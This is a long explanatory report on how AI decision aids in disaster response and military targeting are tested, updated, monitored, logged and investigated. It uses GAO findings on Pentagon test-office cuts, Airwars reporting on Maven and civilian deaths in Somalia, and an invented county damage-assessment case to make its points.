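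NATO leaves most of the detail to its members. Its 2021 principles of responsible use call for AI systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within them throughout their lives, under NATO or national certification procedures. Its revised 2024 strategy aims for a shared testing network across the alliance. The principles set no error rate or number of trials, so two allies whose systems exchange targets can both comply and still have very different evidence that those systems are safe.

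Humanitarian requirements are also mostly principles. The ethical principles that the UN system adopted in 2022 require its organisations to identify and reduce safety risks throughout an AI system's life and to keep it under human oversight. Joint guidance on data responsibility, from the committee that coordinates the main humanitarian organisations, recommends that they assess the harm their use of data could do. Neither document prescribes the order of tests or an acceptable rate of misses. An agency therefore has to set its own standard, preferably before a donor or supplier sets one for it. Two agencies with similar systems could also test each other's, which would give each an independent tester at little cost.

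### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The American rules depend on people to enforce them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the office that independently judges whether US weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes the effects, based on a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report published on 30 June 2026.

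Staffing recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in one year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, mergers and cancellations, so the fall doesn't measure lost scrutiny exactly.

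Fast-track programmes matter most for AI. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one rapid route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The staff also told the GAO that they now cover subjects outside their training.

Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year. He later gave a broader reason for the Pentagon's procurement overhaul: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Accepting more acquisition risk can reduce operational risk when troops lack a defence they need now. But if testers skip a test that would have found a fault, the fault remains, and troops or nearby civilians may be the first to encounter it. The GAO identified this risk but did not report a case of it happening.

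Outsiders may now find it harder to detect such a case, because the Pentagon has stopped publishing the office's test reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

The office in charge of the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy is also short of staff. Another GAO review found that it had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In April, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to *GAO*, UA.News' summary of the coverage. The department agreed to address the shortage, but officials did not expect to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

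### Whether present methods can justify safety-critical use

Sceptics have a strong case. Pappas says machine learning is not yet as reliable as safety-critical systems require. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this unreliability will continue to sharply limit the technology's economic value. It points to benchmark gains that come without guarantees and transfer poorly to real conditions. Models have improved quickly since the National Academies study, but the sceptics' objection concerns worst-case performance, which average scores don't measure.

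The usual reply is that people aren't reliable either. In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, evaluators passed only 48 percent of the plans that people wrote. The wildfire detector would supplement a service that misses about 5 percent of fires and can take up to 51 hours to report one. An agency that rejects a model for being imperfect will keep making its existing errors, which also kill people.

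AMLAS allows this kind of argument because safety targets can be based on an existing system. Hawkins and colleagues describe a comparison in which a model and eight specialists sorted the same eye patients by urgency. The model wrongly marked 13 urgent patients as routine, while one of the specialists wrongly marked 20. Hawkins and colleagues caution that human performance varies considerably, so there may be no single human standard to beat.

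Comparing a system with current practice requires measuring how well current practice performs, and many organisations have never done this. The comparison should be between specialists using the model and specialists working without it, on the same cases, because few agencies intend to use the model without a specialist. It also has to count serious errors separately. A model that corrects 40 small misjudgements but adds two missed building collapses improves the average result, yet people may die because of the two it missed.

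An average miss rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together, which is more likely when sites share software than when each relies on its own staff. Suppose 50 counties each have a duty officer who misses 2 percent of floods, independently of the others. In a storm that floods all 50, one county on average gets no warning. If the counties instead share a model that misses 1 percent, the average falls to half a county, but in about one such storm in a hundred, none of the 50 gets a warning. Counties that lend each other boats may reasonably prefer the officers, or keep both, because counties that were warned can help those that weren't.

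Current methods seem good enough to justify using a system when the conditions are narrow, a separate rule limits the harm, and somebody has measured how well people do the same task. The county's ranked list could qualify. These methods can't support a claim that a catastrophic error will happen less than once in a million cases, because almost nobody can run the three million trials needed to show it.

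Software that recommends targets is harder to justify, because a single error can kill a family and opponents will try to cause errors. The argument that humans also make mistakes has some force here too, since the people who reviewed the Minab school over several years reportedly left it on the target list. But an armed force that relies on this argument should have to publish how often its analysts wrongly approve a protected building with and without the software, measured on the same test cases.

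## Running, updating and investigating a fielded system

A safety case covers one version of a pipeline, run by tested staff in documented conditions. All three change once the system is in use. The supplier sends a better model, an experienced reviewer leaves, and the next storm floods houses instead of tearing off their roofs. Whoever runs the system has to control the changes, look for errors without knowing the right answers, and keep records that can be used to explain a mistake.

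### Changing the system safely

Each release should have one version number that covers the model, the reference data (such as building outlines), the thresholds, the rules, the review screen and, if the pipeline uses a language model, its written instructions. Suppose a county's damage model gives 400 of 500 wrecked houses a score above 0.7, the threshold for sending a team. A new model ranks houses better but gives lower scores, and only 250 of the 500 exceed 0.7. If engineers install it without changing the threshold, the county misses 250 wrecked houses instead of 100.

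Engineers should run the old and new releases on the same test buildings and look at every grade that changes, because overall accuracy can rise while results get worse for some groups. For example, if the new release corrects 90 grades out of 2,000 and gets 50 wrong that used to be right, accuracy rises by two percentage points. But if 40 of those 50 are for mobile homes, the people who live in them are worse off.

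The amount of retesting depends on what the change could upset.

| Change | What it could upset | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the review screen | Whether reviewers notice errors | Operator trial with planted errors |
| Threshold | Misses, false alarms and the reviewers' workload | Recalculate all three from stored test outputs |
| Building outlines | Which pixels count towards which house | Compare a sample with the pictures, then run the pipeline on streets with known damage |
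| Same model, retrained | Anything the model used to get right | All the storms kept out of training, then shadow operation |
| Different model | The whole safety case | Every test |

Teams are most likely to skip the first row, because a layout change looks cosmetic. The last row applies even if the new model does the same job as the old one. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reports that the Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would phase out Claude, the Anthropic language model that helps to power Maven, and that Palantir says alternatives can replace it. They may well be able to, but Claude's test results are not evidence that they can. A supplier can also change a model it hosts without changing the model's name, so the contract should fix the version and require notice before any change.

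After the tests, the new release can run in one district before the whole county gets it. How long this trial lasts should depend on the number of cases it handles. If a fault affects one building in 200, the trial needs about 600 buildings to have a 95 percent chance of including an affected building. A week with only 40 buildings would have an 18 percent chance.

The county also needs a tested way to return to the old release. Knight Capital's staff increased the firm's losses when they went back to old code. According to the SEC's order, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which switched on the faulty old function there as well. Old software may also mishandle new records. If the new release has graded houses as "flooded inside" and the old one has no such grade, the old one may reject those records or treat the houses as undamaged. Staff should practise the return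 on a copy of the new release's records and confirm that the old thresholds are restored too. When a hurricane is approaching, the county should release nothing except a fix for a fault that is already hurting people.

### Access and tampering

Reviewers can do their jobs without being able to change thresholds, and engineers can do theirs without being able to approve damage grades. Changing a threshold should require two people, because one person acting alone could do it by mistake or for a bribe.

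The software can detect a swapped or damaged model file by checking its hash, a short number calculated from the file that almost certainly changes if the file does. Before loading a model, the software compares its hash with the one on the release list. This fails if an intruder can also edit the list, so the list should be kept on a separate system with different passwords. The decision log needs similar protection. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, and the county sends the latest hash to another office every hour, nobody can rewrite yesterday's entries without being detected.

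A matching hash doesn't show that the data were sound to begin with. Suppose engineers retrain the damage model on grades that residents submit with their claims. If residents exaggerate the damage, the model will learn to overestimate it, and every file will still pass the hash check. To catch this, the county can test each retrained model on houses that its own inspectors graded, and keep those grades where no outsider can change them.

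### Monitoring when the truth arrives late or never

A search team may reach a house the next day, an insurer may inspect it in six weeks, and nobody may ever visit the ones that the model passed as undamaged. In the meantime, the county can monitor the inputs and scores. One common measure compares the share of cases in each score band during testing (*b*) with the share now (*a*), and adds up

(*a* − *b*) × ln(*a* / *b*)

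over all the bands. If 70, 20 and 10 percent of buildings had low, middle and high damage scores in the tests, and the shares are now 50, 30 and 20 percent, the total is about 0.18. Banks that monitor credit scores this way commonly ignore values below 0.1 and investigate above 0.25. A high value may come from hazy pictures or simply from a worse storm. The county should therefore also track things that damage doesn't affect, such as the sharpness of the pictures and the share of buildings without an outline.

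The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, costs almost nothing to collect and is easy to misread. If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch and *f* the share of right ones that they reject by mistake, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Two very different systems can have the same rate, even if reviewers never reject a right answer.

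| | Good model, attentive reviewers | Poor model, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 2.5% | 20% |
| Wrong ones that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Approved recommendations that are wrong | 0.5% | 18% |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | about 40 | about 5 |

Only the planted errors in the last row distinguish the two systems. Ten are enough, because more than 99 percent of the time attentive reviewers would catch at least five and inattentive reviewers would catch four or fewer. The team can then estimate the model's error rate by dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. This estimate will be wrong if reviewers also reject good recommendations, so the team should also plant some correct recommendations that look odd.

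Audits of random cases measure errors directly, provided the auditor has better evidence than the reviewer had. If inspectors visit 100 approved houses and find three wrong grades, the true error rate is probably between 0.6 and 8.5 percent. Misses are harder to estimate. Suppose the model passes 9,000 houses as undamaged, and inspectors visit 50 of them and find one wrecked. That suggests 180 missed houses, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 950. The inspectors would learn more by visiting more of the doubtful houses, as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

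Investigations of a fielded system also have to check whether the whole pipeline worked, not only the model. In *Maven's dawn*, Namir Shabibi (2026) of Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, describes an example from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat, who told NPR he was on his way home from work at an olive press, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. A test of the vision model would count the detection as a success because there was a vehicle, even though the pipeline as a whole failed if Barakat's account is right.

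Official findings can be a poor standard for scoring a targeting system. In April 2018, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that a strike near El Buur, in Somalia, had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). Brian Castner of Amnesty International told the American news site that AFRICOM did no investigations on the ground, as far as his organisation could tell. Anyone who used AFRICOM's first announcement to score a targeting system would have counted the strike as correct for a year.

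In October 2026, AFRICOM said that the evidence for 10 to 12 civilian deaths near Jamaame did not meet its "preponderance of the evidence" standard. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command didn't specify whether it had interviewed witnesses. That standard may suit a decision about responsibility, but monitoring teams should record a case that falls short of it as "unknown". Counting it as "no harm" makes the system appear safer whenever investigators fail to look for evidence.

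Some decisions can't be verified even in hindsight. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) gives the example of a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's analysis of enemy troop movements. After the strike, nobody can find out whether the enemy would have attacked. An organisation can audit only the inputs and reasoning behind such decisions, which is a good reason to limit software's role in them.

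### What the log must hold

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. US Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that machine learning had helped find the targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted responsibility and sent his family a letter of condolence. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports that a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of AI use in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

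The second statement makes the first nearly worthless as evidence, because finding no indication means little if no record would contain one. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a standard notice for AI-produced intelligence, which may serve as the necessary label, but somebody would have to carry it through to the record of each strike.

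A log should let an investigator reconstruct a decision without relying on anyone's memory. The right-hand column shows an invented case from the county's damage pipeline, in which a team found a woman trapped in a house listed as undamaged.

| The log holds | Entry for 14 Canal Road |
|---|---|
| Inputs and their ages | Drone picture from Tuesday 10:42, received at 13:05; building outline from the May file |
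| Versions | Release 4.2, which fixes the model, thresholds and screen |
| Output and confidence | "No damage", 0.91; "destroyed", 0.03 |
| What the reviewer saw | A picture taken in March; no warnings |
| For how long | Four seconds, from 15:20:08 |
| The reviewer's choice | Approved |
| Action | 212th of 240 on the list sent at 15:31; team arrived on Wednesday at 09:10 |
| What was true | Back half of the house collapsed |

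The pictures take up most of the space, but at 100 kB each, pictures for 10,000 buildings fill only 1 GB. They show people's homes, so the county should limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them.

### Reconstructing the error at 14 Canal Road

The investigators first run the same picture and outline through release 4.2. They get "no damage" at 0.91 again, which rules out a random glitch and suggests that the log is complete.

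Next they change one thing at a time. On the screen, the outline lies six metres east of the house and mostly covers a driveway. When they move it into place, the same model grades the house "destroyed" with a score of 0.84. The model could recognise the damage, but the software had given it the wrong patch of ground to assess.

The reviewer's four-second review was close to her median of five seconds that afternoon, and she caught 17 of the 20 errors that testers planted that day. The short time therefore doesn't show that she was careless. According to the log of her screen, the new picture was still loading over a slow link, so she saw the house as it had looked in March and answered correctly for that picture.

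An update caused the old picture to appear. Release 4.1 left the frame blank until the new picture arrived. Release 4.2, installed ten days before the storm, filled it with the latest available picture so that the page looked finished. The team had classed the change as cosmetic and skipped the operator trial.

With the right grade, the house would have been ninth on the list, and a team would probably have arrived at about 17:00 on Tuesday, 16 hours sooner. The rule that every street gets a visit within 24 hours prevented a longer delay.

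Before they finish their report, the investigators search the log for other houses with the same faults. They find 61 with a misplaced outline and an old picture on the screen. Teams have not yet visited eight of these houses, so they go there immediately. An old picture can also do harm on its own. If the model correctly graded a house "destroyed" but the reviewer saw a March picture of it intact, she may have overruled the model, so the search has to include those cases too.

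A mistake looks obvious once people know the outcome. To find out whether another reviewer would have done better, the investigators can mix the case in with 30 others and give them all to three people who don't know the outcome.

If the log had recorded only the reviewer's approval and the time, the county would probably have blamed her, sent her for training and left both faults in place. An investigation can also stop too early if it finds that everyone followed procedure and doesn't go on to examine the procedures. According to the Pulitzer Center (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry into the El Buur strike acknowledged the deaths of the woman and child but found that the strike had followed standard procedures.

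### Who is responsible for what

Müller and colleagues divide the people around a military AI system into developers, who build it; users, who act on its output; and integrators, who fit it into an existing organisation. Integrators can be project managers, lawyers, systems engineers or experts in screen design. They tell developers how people will use the system and make sure users understand what it displays. In *Integrators at War* (2025), an earlier version of the article, the researchers note that a fielded system still needs maintenance, updates and a plan for emergency shutdown. They also observe that people commonly blame failures on "design faults" or "user error", which leaves out the integrators.

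One of their examples involves no AI. In 2025, senior US officials discussed a coming military operation in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. An official's phone had saved the journalist's number under another name because of an automatic contact suggestion. The encryption worked, but nobody had the job of confirming that each number belonged to the right person.

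Their article is mainly about decisions to go to war and supports its argument with historical examples and an imagined case. It does not measure whether integrators reduce errors. The argument is still persuasive, because the fault at Canal Road also lay between components that different people owned.

One reasonable arrangement for a decision aid is to make the supplier responsible for the model's accuracy within stated conditions, and the integrator responsible for the connections between components, including updates and rollback. The operator would examine each case and report problems. The commander, or the head of the emergency office, would set the thresholds and the pace, provide enough reviewers and accept the remaining risk.

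Contracts can leave gaps in this division even when everybody keeps to them. Suppose the model supplier's contract requires the county to provide accurate outlines, and the integrator's contract covers only connecting them "as provided". The mapping office drew the outlines for property taxes and tolerates errors of ten metres. If the head of the emergency office also assumes that the software would reject a bad outline, nobody checks the outlines.

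Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC that the customer is always responsible for Maven's output because a human makes the final decision (*Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*). That fairly describes who decides to fire, but it doesn't settle who should test whether a ten-year-old record can pass through the software without a warning. A commander can't test that from the screen.

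A fielded system may have several suppliers. Katrina Manson told Democracy Now! that the AI company Clarifai worked on Maven, while Palantir made the interface. The company that supplies a vision model may never learn how another company's interface displays the model's scores.

An agency can close such gaps by listing every check in the pipeline, naming one party responsible for each, and specifying the evidence that party must produce. The contracts should also give the agency readable logs, continued access to the previous release and the supplier's help in an investigation. For armed forces, CSET recommends a responsible-AI officer in each unit, modelled on existing safety programmes, who documents system flaws and user mistakes and reports incidents to a higher authority. The officer should be able to report a commander's decision to cut review time as well as software faults, because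 otherwise most reports will be about software.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

On 18 November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of civilian harm in Somalia, where Maven's vision models arrived in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. Shabibi compared the strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before the models arrived with those in the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's version. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) gives the same counts of strikes and deaths. The deaths per strike are calculated from these counts.

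| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths match the rise in strikes, and the other 19 or so match the higher number of deaths per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence by itself. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones harmed civilians, which fits the reported shares, a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time.

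The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) lists several other changes from the same period that could explain the rise, although its headline can be read as blaming AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there no longer required near certainty that civilians would be safe, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve them. The military also used private contractors more. The Obama administration had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military.

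Maven's effect is hard to separate from these causes because Maven may have led to some of the additional strikes. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, but looser rules would also have produced more strikes without any AI. The data also don't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, if the new rules alone would have led to even more.

The counts have weaknesses too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the data from before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the organisation recording the strikes changed during the later period. That page also estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The two minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 in only four years, more than the low end of that range. The analysis probably includes strikes with a weaker link to US forces. Several forces carry out such strikes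 in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. Narrow criteria can miss US strikes, because the United States has a history of passing off covert strikes as someone else's.

Manson's book reports that the first Maven models detected objects in new terrain with less than 30 percent accuracy, and sometimes less than 10 percent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

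The Intercept's article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply includes no figures. In early 2020, AFRICOM maintained that its strikes had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, the woman and child at El Buur. According to The Intercept (2020), AFRICOM's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Governments can also be slow to accept that they killed civilians for reasons unrelated to AI. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report from August 2026 about attacks in Yemen the year before.

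The analysis supports Shabibi's narrower finding that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia. To go further, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, so they could compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. Even then, Maven could look worse than it was if commanders used it for harder targets. A force could solve that problem by randomly choosing which teams get the software first, whenever it has too few licences or trainers for everyone at once.

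Relief agencies have better evidence about outcomes, mainly because they know whom they paid and by which rule, but this evidence also has gaps. The Togo study shows that a model chose recipients more accurately than the available alternatives, and the Bangladesh survey suggests that early payments triggered by a conventional river forecast helped. Neither study alone shows that a learned model left families better fed, so that conclusion requires combining the two.
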